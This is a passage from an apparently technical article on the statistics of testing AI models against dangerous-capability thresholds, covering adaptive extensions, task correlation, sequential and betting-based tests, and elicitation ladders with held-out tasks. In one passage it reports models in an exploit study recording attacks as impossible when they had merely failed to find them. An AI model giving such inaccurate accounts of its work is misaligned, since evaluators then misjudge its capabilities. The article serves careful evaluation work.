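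Conditional power is only approximate here, because successes come in whole numbers. If the model's true rate is the 26% seen so far, its exact binomial chance of passing is 54% at 200 runs, not 59%, and about 86% at 390. The false-alarm rate remains acceptable, at about 2.4% over the whole design for a model whose true rate is exactly 20%.

As in the drug trials, the overall gain is modest. If the model's true rate is 28%, about a third of tests fall in the promising zone. The rule raises the chance of detecting the crossing from 76% to about 82%, with an average of 237 runs per test. A fixed test of 237 runs would detect the crossing about as often.

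### Repeated runs on a few tasks

These calculations assume that each run uses a different task. Writing hundreds of good tasks is expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to write 20 and run each of them five times. Those 100 runs provide less information than runs on 100 different tasks would, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs on the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if the model always solves or always fails each task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the standard correction for R runs per task, known as the design effect:

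design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ρ

The design effect is the variance of the score divided by the variance it would have if the same number of runs were independent. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same task, it is 2.2, so the 100 runs are worth about 45 independent ones. The standard error of the score rises from 4.0 to 5.9 percentage points, and the z-score for 26 successes falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. That is below the promising zone, so the evaluator should not extend the test.

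Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. Suppose the model would succeed on 20% of hacking tasks in general, and the evaluator runs the same 20 tasks ten times each with the usual pass mark of 52 out of 200. The false-alarm rate is roughly 15%. If the evaluator extends to 20 runs per task and uses the pass mark for 400 runs, which is 96, the false-alarm rate rises to roughly 22%. The pass mark falls from 26% to 24% because the test looks more precise, but most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which hasn't changed.

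A correlation of 0.3 is at the low end of what researchers have measured. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran general-assistant tasks up to 64 times each and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation, on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the correlation for task completion ranged from 0.27 to 0.31.

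Coding tasks tend to have higher correlations. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

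### Which tasks the threshold is about

Whether repeated runs are a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) distinguishes the success rate on the tasks in the test from the success rate on the wider population they represent. If the threshold is a score on a fixed set of 20 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, because a repeat of the test would use the same ones. The only chance variation is between runs of the same task, and it is smaller than the ordinary binomial formula implies.

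With 26 successes from 20 tasks run five times each, the two questions give quite different values of z:

| Within-task correlation | z for hacking tasks in general | z for these 20 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.74 | 0.75 | 2.9 |

In the bottom row, the same score is either unremarkable or clear evidence of a crossing. Zhou and colleagues found the same difference in their coding data. For the typical model, a confidence interval that pooled all the runs was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as needed for the 99 problems tested.

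A capability threshold usually concerns a general ability, such as breaking into networks, and the evaluator's 20 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker could try. The evaluator should therefore normally use the middle column, and should write down which question the test answers before testing starts. Otherwise the evaluator could easily pick the more convenient z after seeing the score.

### New tasks or more repeats

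When the question is about tasks in general, an extension needs new tasks. With a threshold of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the score changes like this:

| Total runs | Tasks and runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.4 |
| 400 | 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 5.2 |
| 200 | 40 tasks, 5 runs each | 4.2 |
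| 400 | 80 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.0 |
| 400 | 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.0 |

Quadrupling the number of runs on the same 20 tasks barely reduces the standard error, and no number of repeats would bring it below 4.9 points. If the model's score stayed at 26%, its z could not exceed about 1.2. Repeats help even less when the correlation is higher. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single run per problem.

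There are still some good reasons to repeat tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues point out that repeats are the only way to gain precision once the evaluator has used every available task. Repeats can also be the better buy if new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per task:

R* = √( (within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

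With a correlation of 0.3, the ratio of the variances is 0.7/0.3, and five runs per task is the best choice when a new task costs about 11 times as much as a run. In Zhou and colleagues' coding data, where repeats add much less, a new problem would have to cost about 88 times as much. A hacking task that takes an expert several days to build could easily exceed either figure if runs cost $10 each, so an evaluator might sensibly choose several runs per task when planning the test. But repeating the original 20 tasks still isn't a good way to extend the test, because the uncertainty from choosing those tasks remains.

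Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate the correlation, which they can't do with a single run per task. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task.

New tasks help less if they closely resemble the old ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only ten. Software tasks from the same code repository were far less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.04, but forty tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. An evaluator who makes 20 new hacking tasks by changing the passwords in the old ones therefore gains very little information.

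The promising-zone formulas still work for clustered runs if the evaluator counts tasks instead of runs. Suppose the plan is 40 tasks with five runs each, with a look after 20 tasks and a cap of 80 tasks. The promising zone is 28 to 32 successes in the first 100 runs, and the pass mark for the planned 200 runs is 57 instead of 52. The extra tasks have to be ready before the look, because tasks written after the evaluator sees which ones the model failed may be easier or harder than the first 20.

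These numbers depend on a correlation that the evaluator has to estimate, and 20 tasks are too few to estimate it well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual normal-approximation methods can badly understate uncertainty in small evaluations. In Qiu's test with ten templates, intervals that used only the variation between those templates contained the true score 85% of the time, not the intended 95%. More cautious methods can be too strict for small evaluations. In simulations for *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which deals with when to trust an automated judge, methods with guaranteed validity for clustered data approved nothing until there were hundreds of tasks.

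Qiu solves this by taking the correlation from other data. In most of the designs tested on the software benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted to within about 3% how much a typical new system's score would vary. Results from three systems were nearly as good. An evaluator who has run the same tasks on earlier models can use those results to set the zone and pass marks in advance. But the correlation varied between systems, so it makes sense to check it again once the new model's results are in.

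### When successes are rare

The normal approximation also fails when the threshold is very low. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and the evaluator runs the model once on each of 100 different tasks. Three successes give a z of 2.0, which looks significant. But a model exactly at the threshold would get three or more successes about 8% of the time. That is more than three times the intended false-alarm rate, so the correct pass mark is four successes.

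The promising-zone rule also becomes erratic. If the evaluator plans 200 runs and checks the results after 100, they can add runs only if the model has succeeded exactly three times, because two successes fall below the zone and four fall above it.

The observed success rate is also a poor predictor of the remaining results. Suppose the model succeeds once in the first 100 runs. The exact pass mark for 200 runs is six, so it needs five more successes. It has about a 0.3% chance of getting them if its true rate is the 1% seen so far, but a 37% chance if its true rate is 4%. A score of zero is even less helpful, because the formula then uses a success rate of zero, even though a model with a true rate of 2% would fail all of its first 100 runs about 13% of the time.

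For a low threshold, the evaluator should therefore calculate conditional power at the smallest success rate that would matter, as Hsiao and colleagues do for drug trials. The evaluator should set the pass marks using exact binomial probabilities.

Showing that a rare ability is absent takes many runs. A stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 failures in a row before an evaluator treats a 1% success rate as ruled out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a similar calculation for harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce none, that result is 0.77 times as likely when the true rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. By the same formula, the evaluator would need about 6,000 prompts without a harmful output to lower that ratio to 1 in 20.

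### Tests that stop at a threshold

The promising-zone rule schedules one look at the results, but an AI evaluator can often schedule many. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, proposes evaluating models with group sequential tests, with a look after each batch of results and the same critical value for z at every look. It includes one rule for stopping once the evaluator can be confident that a model's score is above or below a preset threshold, and another for stopping when a useful result has become unlikely.

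They tried it on stored results for 206 models that work with both images and text. Measuring a model's score to within 2.5 points took about 80% fewer examples than running the full benchmark. In another experiment, they discarded models scoring below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. This used 30% of the full sample, compared with 50% without the threshold rule, because testing stopped early for 86 weak models.

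For an evaluator with a capability threshold, the most useful part of the framework is the rule for deciding whether a score has crossed it. The statistical guarantee assumes independent observations, so the evaluator still has to account for repeated runs of the same task. The savings also come from benchmarks with thousands of questions, and a test with 200 runs has far fewer runs to cut.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, to check whether an agent's success rate has fallen after a change to its software. The evaluator updates the evidence after every run and stops when the evidence clearly favours one of two success rates. In the paper's main example, the null hypothesis is that the agent still succeeds at least 90% of the time. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 109. The sequential test averages 52 runs if the agent is still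 at 90%, and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. This is the reversed form of the null, so a false alarm means wrongly declaring that the agent has fallen below 90%.

### optstop and precision

AISI's tool for deciding when a test has enough runs, optstop, has a different aim. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's success rate given the results so far. Testing stops under either of two rules:

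- The interval is narrow enough. With the default settings, this means a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide.
- The interval has stopped getting noticeably narrower, so further runs would add little.

The software applies these rules both to repeated runs of a single task and to the whole group of tasks, so it can stop repeating a task the model always solves while continuing with the others. If neither rule stops the test, it runs to its planned budget.

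Stopping early is riskiest when the model rarely succeeds, because a run of failures can make the estimate look precise before the first success appears. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. At the default settings, the unmultiplied interval must then be less than 1 percentage point wide. The second rule also becomes five times stricter.

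Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Nearly all had 2,000 planned runs, ten on each of 200 tasks. The tool would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs, and 59% to 84% with pass-or-fail scoring. On average, the shortened tests gave scores within 0.6 points of the full ones on a 100-point scale. AISI notes that the reduction may be smaller for tests with fewer planned runs. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard for rare successes, since even the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

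optstop uses the same precision target however far the score is from a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, it would end the test at an interval of 18% to 22%, when the model could still be on either side, but continue at an interval of 50% to 60%, when the model has plainly crossed. The safeguard doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on whether the success rate is below 1%, not on how close the rate is to the threshold. Pilditch acknowledges that rules based on evidence for or against a hypothesis are better suited to deciding between preset alternatives.

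An evaluator could adapt optstop to stop only when the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, but this would not guarantee a 2.5% false-alarm rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The estimate is also only of the average success rate on the tasks tested, so it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those tasks.

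optstop is better suited to measuring many abilities cheaply. An evaluator could use it for a first round of tests and spend the savings on the few scores that turn out to be close to a threshold. The second stage would then need its own pass mark and fresh runs, or a combined analysis planned in advance.

### Tests that are valid whenever they stop

Anytime-valid tests give the evaluator the most freedom to add runs, because they keep the false-alarm rate within its limit even if the evaluator checks the results after every run and stops or continues for any reason. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) explains these tests for trials where every patient gets the drug and each result is a success or a failure. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is at or below a fixed value, as in a test against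 a capability threshold.

The test can be described as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if the true success rate were at the threshold. If the model is at or below the threshold, the stake will not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The evaluator can therefore declare that the model has crossed the threshold as soon as the stake reaches 40. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) contrasts this with a group sequential trial, where investigators have to divide the 2.5% among planned looks at the data. In the betting test, the required stake stays at 40 however many times the evaluator looks.

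For a threshold of 20%, an evaluator who wants to detect a model with a true success rate of 30% multiplies the stake by 1.5 (0.3/0.2) after each success and by 0.875 (0.7/0.8) after each failure. After 26 successes in 100 runs, the stake is only about 1.9. If the model kept succeeding 26% of the time, the stake would reach 40 after about 560 runs in total. With a 30% success rate from the start, it would reach 40 after about 130 runs.

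The first figure is high partly because the evaluator bet on the wrong success rate. With bets designed for 26%, the stake would reach 40 after about 350 runs. A test that can be stopped at any time still needs stronger evidence. In the promising-zone example, 94 successes in 390 runs were just enough to pass, but with these bets they would bring the stake to only about 5.

Baas and colleagues reduce this drawback by setting a maximum number of runs and basing the size of each bet on the current stake and the number of runs left. In their exact calculations, these designs have power and average sample sizes competitive with those of standard trial designs. Testing can also stop early if the stake reaches zero, because no further success can restore it.

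For an evaluator, the main attraction is that an unplanned extension remains valid. If a developer finds more money for computing or delays a release, the evaluator can continue the same test without calculating a new pass mark. But each bet has to be fixed before its result is known, and the elicitation has to stay the same. The evaluator also can't discard a bad first attempt and restart with a new stake of 1.

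Repeated runs of the same task are still a problem for these tests, because the evaluator would be betting as if each run were independent. One remedy is to place a single bet on each task's average score, using a version of the test that Baas and colleagues describe for results anywhere between 0 and 1. If the evaluator draws the tasks at random, the guarantee still holds for tasks in general. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops other tests for grouped results, although some of their guarantees are only approximate.

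Other researchers apply the same idea to a model's score on a fixed benchmark. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds a confidence interval that stays valid after every question, and uses earlier models' records to choose the next question. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than the paper's more elaborate methods. *CELEUS* (2026) also treats the set of questions as fixed, so its guarantee covers the score the model would get on the whole set. Both methods could save runs when a threshold is a score on a particular benchmark, but they don't show how the model would do on new tasks.

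## Adding stronger elicitation, which changes what is measured

The trial mathematics works for extra runs because every run has the same underlying success rate. A larger token budget, better agent software or a round of fine-tuning changes that rate. This is most like raising the dose halfway through a drug trial and then counting all the patients together. The change can be large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

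In the promising-zone example with a 20% threshold, a model with 26 successes in its first 100 runs needs 68 more in the next 290 to pass. If its true rate is exactly 20%, it has about an 8% chance of getting them. If the evaluator also raises the token budget for the extra runs, and this lifts the true rate from 20% to 26%, the chance of passing rises to about 86%. An adjusted pass mark can't correct this, because its calculation also assumes that a model at the threshold before the interim look is still at the threshold afterwards.

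The two kinds of effort differ in other ways too:

| | More runs | Stronger elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the precision of the score | the success rate itself |
| Unit of effort | runs | tokens, staff time or fine-tuning compute |
| Results before and after the look | can go into one total | describe different tests |
| Forecast of the final result | conditional power | an estimate of what the next improvement will add |
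| Main causes of false alarms | chance, and looks that the analysis ignores | picking the luckiest setup, or exceeding the attacker's means |
| Main remedy | a zone and pass marks set in advance | a final score on held-out tasks |

### What a false alarm means

If the attackers the evaluator is worried about could use the larger token budget, the 86% is the chance of correctly detecting that the model can cross the threshold in their hands, not an error rate. If they could use only the smaller budget, a result above the threshold is a false alarm. With stronger elicitation, a false alarm therefore means declaring that an actor with stated resources could cross the threshold when that actor could not.

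When UK AISI matches elicitation to an actor, it considers the actor's technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat scores at large token budgets as evidence about well-resourced actors, and scores at small budgets as evidence about how accessible an ability is to everyone else. An attacker may be able to fine-tune a model if the developer publishes its weights or a thief could steal them, but not if the attacker can only send prompts.

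*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity that makes such a claim precise. A search for better prompts or software, with a budget B, ends by choosing one setup, and θ(B) is the average success rate of the chosen setup on new tasks. If B stands for the attacker's resources, the evaluator's claim is that θ(B) is above 20%. θ(B) differs from the best score found during the search, which partly reflects luck.

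The scoring also has to match what the actor can do. In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any answer it submitted during a run was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. An attacker who can't recognise the right answer would not get the higher solve rate from the main analysis.

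### Picking the best of several setups

Suppose an evaluator tries ten setups, such as different prompts or versions of the agent software, and runs each one 100 times. All ten have a true success rate of 18%, which is below the 20% threshold. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.18 × 0.82/100), or 3.8 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the expected best score is about 24%. At least one setup will score above 20% about 95% of the time.

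A pass mark reduces false alarms, but not enough when the evaluator picks the best of several setups. With 100 runs, a single setup needs at least 29 successes to show that the threshold has been crossed, and a setup whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold reaches that mark 2.0% of the time. If the evaluator tries ten such setups and applies the same pass mark to the best one, the false-alarm rate is about 18%.

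This inflation is smaller when all the setups attempt the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every score. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the highest of the ten would average about 22% instead of 24%. The top-scoring setup's lead may also be partly real. If the setups' true rates varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, about as much as the scores vary by chance, roughly half of its lead over the average would be real.

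*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect, known as the winner's curse. A language model wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time, and the researchers compared the best-scoring version's apparent gain with its gain on separate items. Across nine settings, the gain on separate items was smaller by about as much as the noise in the scores would predict.

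*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 public benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the corrected score was 78.3%. The paper tests its method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

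Running every setup more often would reduce the inflation, but by Xu and colleagues' formula, the evaluator in the example would need about 3,500 runs of each of the ten setups to bring the expected inflation below one point. Hiding the weaker results makes the problem harder for outsiders to see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how AI companies could raise their scores on a public leaderboard by privately testing several versions of a model and retracting the weaker scores.

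### Development tasks and held-out tasks

A solution that uses fewer resources is to improve the elicitation on one set of tasks and measure the final score on another. In the example, the evaluator chooses the best of the ten setups and then runs it on 100 tasks that were not used to choose it. The model then scores 18% on average and has about a 0.5% chance of reaching the pass mark of 29.

Under 2024 guidelines from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluators first improve prompts, software and fine-tuning on a development suite, then run the best version on a separate test suite. A much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite suggests that the improvements suit only the development tasks.

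A case study from the same year shows that the gains can be modest on held-out tasks. METR (2024) tried a series of increasingly elaborate agents, built on versions of GPT-4, on 195 such tasks. OpenAI's further training of the model raised a simple agent's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR had only limited access to fine-tuning and expected that further improvements were possible.

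The separation has since become official advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends three separate sets of tasks:

- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
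- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator should not look at during tuning

Under the guidance, evaluators should also record every setting they tried and discarded. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened that draft for comment until the end of March 2026.

These proportions are only a starting point, and they can leave too few tasks for a decision near a threshold. Suppose an evaluator has 200 hacking tasks, tunes on 150 and keeps 50 for the final score, with one run each. The pass mark for a 20% threshold is 17 successes, and a model with a true rate of 30% reaches it only 32% of the time. If the evaluator instead tunes on 50 tasks and keeps 150, the pass mark is 41 and that chance rises to about 79%. The network notes that the number of tasks in the tuning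 set matters more than the percentage. An evaluator who expects a close result should first decide how many held-out tasks the final test needs, and tune on the rest.

Once an evaluator has read the model's failures on held-out tasks and changed the setup in response, those tasks become development tasks, and the evaluator needs new held-out tasks for the next final score.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to make better use of a limited supply of tasks. After the search ends, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of setups and repeatedly splits a fresh pool of tasks in two. In each split, one part determines how much weight each setup gets and the other supplies the scores. The evaluator then averages the results over all the splits. The method gives an approximate confidence interval that accounts for the choice among setups.

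However, the weights in their main experiments barely favour the better setups. A setup that scores 30% gets only about 13% more weight than one that scores 18%, so the result is close to a plain average over the shortlist. An attacker would use the best setup, so an evaluator adopting the method would need to change its settings to favour high scores much more strongly. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not cover simply picking the top scorer, though.

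### Testing several levels of elicitation

When a model scores near a threshold, the evaluator will often strengthen the elicitation in steps. The simplest approach is to use development tasks to decide whether to continue and to score the held-out tasks only once, at the last step. That single test can use the full 2.5% false-alarm allowance, but the evaluator has to complete every step before finding out whether the model has crossed the threshold.

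The evaluator can get a valid answer at each rung by fixing the ladder in advance and dividing the allowance among the rungs. An equal division among four rungs gives each 0.625%. The pass mark for 100 runs then rises from 29 to 31, and the chance of detecting a model whose true rate on a given rung is 30% falls from 62% to 45%. If the evaluator instead gives half of the allowance to the strongest rung and divides the rest equally, the pass mark is 30 on the strongest rung and 32 on each of the others.

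This works even if the scores on different rungs are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same reasoning to test several candidate prompts that the researchers fix before looking at the test data. The evaluator can use the same held-out tasks for all four rungs, as long as nobody uses the results from one rung to design the next.

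Another option is to use a combination test on the results from two elicitation setups. Suppose the model succeeds in 26 of 100 runs with the original setup (z = 1.5) and 27 of 100 runs on new tasks with a stronger one (z = 1.75). Neither score reaches the 29 needed to pass alone, but with equal weights the combined z is (1.5 + 1.75)/√2, or 2.30, which passes. The null hypothesis is now that neither setup has a true success rate above the 20% threshold, so rejecting it shows that at least one does, but not which one.

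That may be enough for a capability threshold, because if an attacker could use either setup, the developer needs stronger safeguards whichever one is above 20%. An evaluator who wants to know which setup is above 20% can use a closed test, which *Adaptive designs for subpopulation analysis optimizing utility functions* describes for trials that may narrow to one group of patients. The evaluator declares a setup above the threshold only if both the combined test and that setup's own test pass. In the example, the stronger setup's own z of 1.75 is below 1.96, so the evaluator cannot declare that setup above the threshold.

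Drug trials already use these methods to choose among doses. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guide to reporting adaptive trials, describes a trial that compared three doses of crofelemer with a placebo. The investigators picked the best dose after the first stage, tested it on new patients, and combined the results from both stages in a closed test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate for the whole trial. Hampson and Jennison (2014), in *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials*, found that the choice of final test substantially affects the power of such trials.

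*Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* notes that some less flexible alternatives to the combination test require investigators either to continue with a single treatment or to fix in advance the number of treatments at each stage. That would restrict an evaluator who doesn't yet know how many setups will be worth continuing.

Each of these trials measures the same outcome throughout. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, a review, warns that it is unclear how to combine two phases whose objectives or endpoints are similar but different. An evaluator has the same difficulty if the first rung represents an amateur with a small token budget and the second represents a well-funded group, and then needs a separate result for each actor.

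Combination tests can also do badly when the first rung is weak. If the model succeeds in 10 of 100 runs with a poor setup (z = −2.5) and 32 of 100 with a good one (z = 3.0), the combined z is only 0.35. Dividing the allowance between the two rungs would give a pass mark of 30 successes, which the good setup exceeds. Ladders usually start with their weakest setup, so dividing the allowance is generally the better choice.

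### When to add stronger elicitation

Stronger elicitation has no equivalent of the conditional power formula, because the evaluator doesn't know how much the next improvement will raise the success rate. The evaluator can use two simpler triggers instead. With a level trigger, the evaluator adds effort when the current score is close to the threshold. With a projection trigger, the evaluator adds effort when the score would reach the threshold at the cap if it kept rising with token budget as it has so far.

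The triggers can give different results. Suppose the threshold is 20%, the current token budget is 8 million and the cap is 50 million. The level trigger requires a score of at least 15%, and the projection trigger requires a projected score of at least 20%.

| Model | Score at 2 million tokens | Score at 8 million | Projected score at 50 million | Level trigger | Projection trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
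| A | 16% | 17% | 18% | add effort | stop |
| B | 2% | 12% | 25% | stop | add effort |
| C | 5% | 16% | 31% | add effort | add effort |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | stop | stop |

The level trigger misses model B, which is well below the threshold but improving quickly. The projection trigger misses model A because its score barely rises with more tokens. That would be a good reason not to give it more tokens, but better agent software or fine-tuning might still add the missing 3 points.

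Both triggers miss model D, which might lack the relevant ability or just have a broken tool. With better software, a model that always failed can start to succeed regularly, as happened on Kim and colleagues' question-answering task. An evaluator should therefore check some failed runs for every model, whatever its score.

The projection is also imprecise. If the scores for model B come from 100 runs, the approximate 95% confidence interval for its score at 50 million tokens is 11% to 39%. Even if its true projected score is 25%, about a quarter of such tests would give a projection below 20%.

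An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing a model that has crossed the threshold by adding elicitation effort when either trigger is met. This costs more, but it doesn't have to raise the false-alarm rate. In a clinical trial, the lower edge of the promising zone helps control that rate because the final test reuses the interim results. If a model's final score comes entirely from new held-out runs, a lucky result on the development tasks may lead the evaluator to spend money on unneeded elicitation, but it doesn't count toward the score.

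### A ladder of steps

A ladder could have four steps, starting with the cheapest:

| Step | Main cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read failed runs and repair faults | hours or days of staff time | no easily repaired faults remain on the development tasks |
| Raise the token budget and help the model keep working | tokens | the score reaches a plateau, or spending reaches the cap |
| Improve the tools and agent software | days or weeks of staff time | the remaining failures resist repair, or staff time reaches the cap |
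| Fine-tune the model | training compute, staff time and access to fine-tuning | another round no longer raises the development score, or spending reaches the cap |

When an evaluator stops a step because of a plateau or resistant failures, they normally move to the next one, if the actor could take it too. The evaluator can stop the whole process when the held-out score clearly passes the threshold. The order of the steps may also change with circumstances. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, 100 long runs cost about $1,000, which is less than the staff time for many software improvements would cost.

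METR's guidelines help with repairs by sorting failures into three types. Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, the software may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures where a fix for one task could cause trouble on another. For instance, having a model check its work less may keep it from running out of tokens on one task but lead to more mistakes on another.

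METR advises evaluators to fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test. They should try to fix real failures on the development tasks, but leave any that appear in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs, the third type of failure, either way. Evaluators can stop working on the development tasks once they have dealt with all spurious failures and all major types of failure, or after fixing the five most important causes if doing so only reveals new types of failure. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the three types behave as expected.

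Repairs during the final test can cause false alarms, because evaluators look for faults mainly in failed runs. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 18% is tested on 100 runs, and an evaluator wrongly classifies 20 of its failures as spurious. Rerunning those 20 adds 3.6 successes on average, raising the expected score to 21.6%. Counting them as successes instead, which METR also allows, raises it to 38%. A written definition of a spurious failure is therefore as important as the pass mark. METR suggests that a third party check how the evaluator handled each failure, and warns against using repairs and reruns to lower the total score.

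At the token step, the evaluator has to distinguish a real plateau from a model stopping early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) gave two models up to 2,000 turns to exploit known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. More than 90% of runs in the original setup ended early because the model stopped using its tools. One model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, achieved 32.4% of the possible attack capabilities on the 21 easier tasks. Prompting it to continue and summarising its earlier work raised this to 53.3%.

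These longer runs also seemed to reach a plateau. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 capabilities per run between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Kang and colleagues noticed that the models' summaries often recorded an attack as impossible when they had merely failed to find it. They changed the software to label such conclusions as unproven, and to start again from a summary whenever the model repeatedly stopped. MiMo's score rose to 67.0% with the same limit on turns. (The scores count a capability if any of three runs achieved it, so an average run would score lower.)

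Therefore, if a model's score stops rising with more tokens, that is a good reason to stop adding tokens in that setup, but not to conclude that the model has reached its limit.

The cap needs separate figures for tokens, staff time and fine-tuning compute. In its example protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously, METR (2024) suggested a month and less than $2 million as a reasonable limit for one evaluation. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out its elicitation guidelines within a month, but noted that finding and correcting failures could still take a lot of work.

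### Reaching the cap with a score near the threshold

Suppose the evaluator reaches the cap and the model succeeds in 22 of 100 held-out runs with the strongest setup. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 31%, assuming each run uses a different task. The score is above the 20% threshold but below the pass mark of 29. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 20%, the evaluator would need a score of 11 or less. Any score from 12 to 28 is inconclusive.

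The evaluator can add held-out runs with the setup now fixed, and the promising-zone rule applies again if the plan includes an interim look. If there is no budget for that, the evaluator can report that the test did not show a crossing by an actor with the stated resources. It would be wrong to report that the model is below the threshold. A useful report would also include:

- the held-out score and its confidence interval at each rung the evaluator scored
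- the tokens, staff time and fine-tuning compute spent, and the actor these represent
- how fast the score was still rising when testing stopped
- which failures remained, and which of them resisted repair
- every setup the evaluator tried, including those that did worse

METR's example protocol has a stricter rule for evaluators who need to be confident that a model is below a threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, they either rerun all the tasks, correcting for repeated looks at the data, or treat the model as above the threshold. This is close to an escalation rule, but it only adds runs of the same tasks, and new tasks would help more.

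The protocol deals with elicitation separately, by adjusting the score for improvements that others might make later. If a developer's team can't find large, easy gains in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that there are none. But a team can overlook a simple trick, and general progress in agent software can make a difficult improvement easy. In its guidelines, METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and ideally another team would then try to find one.

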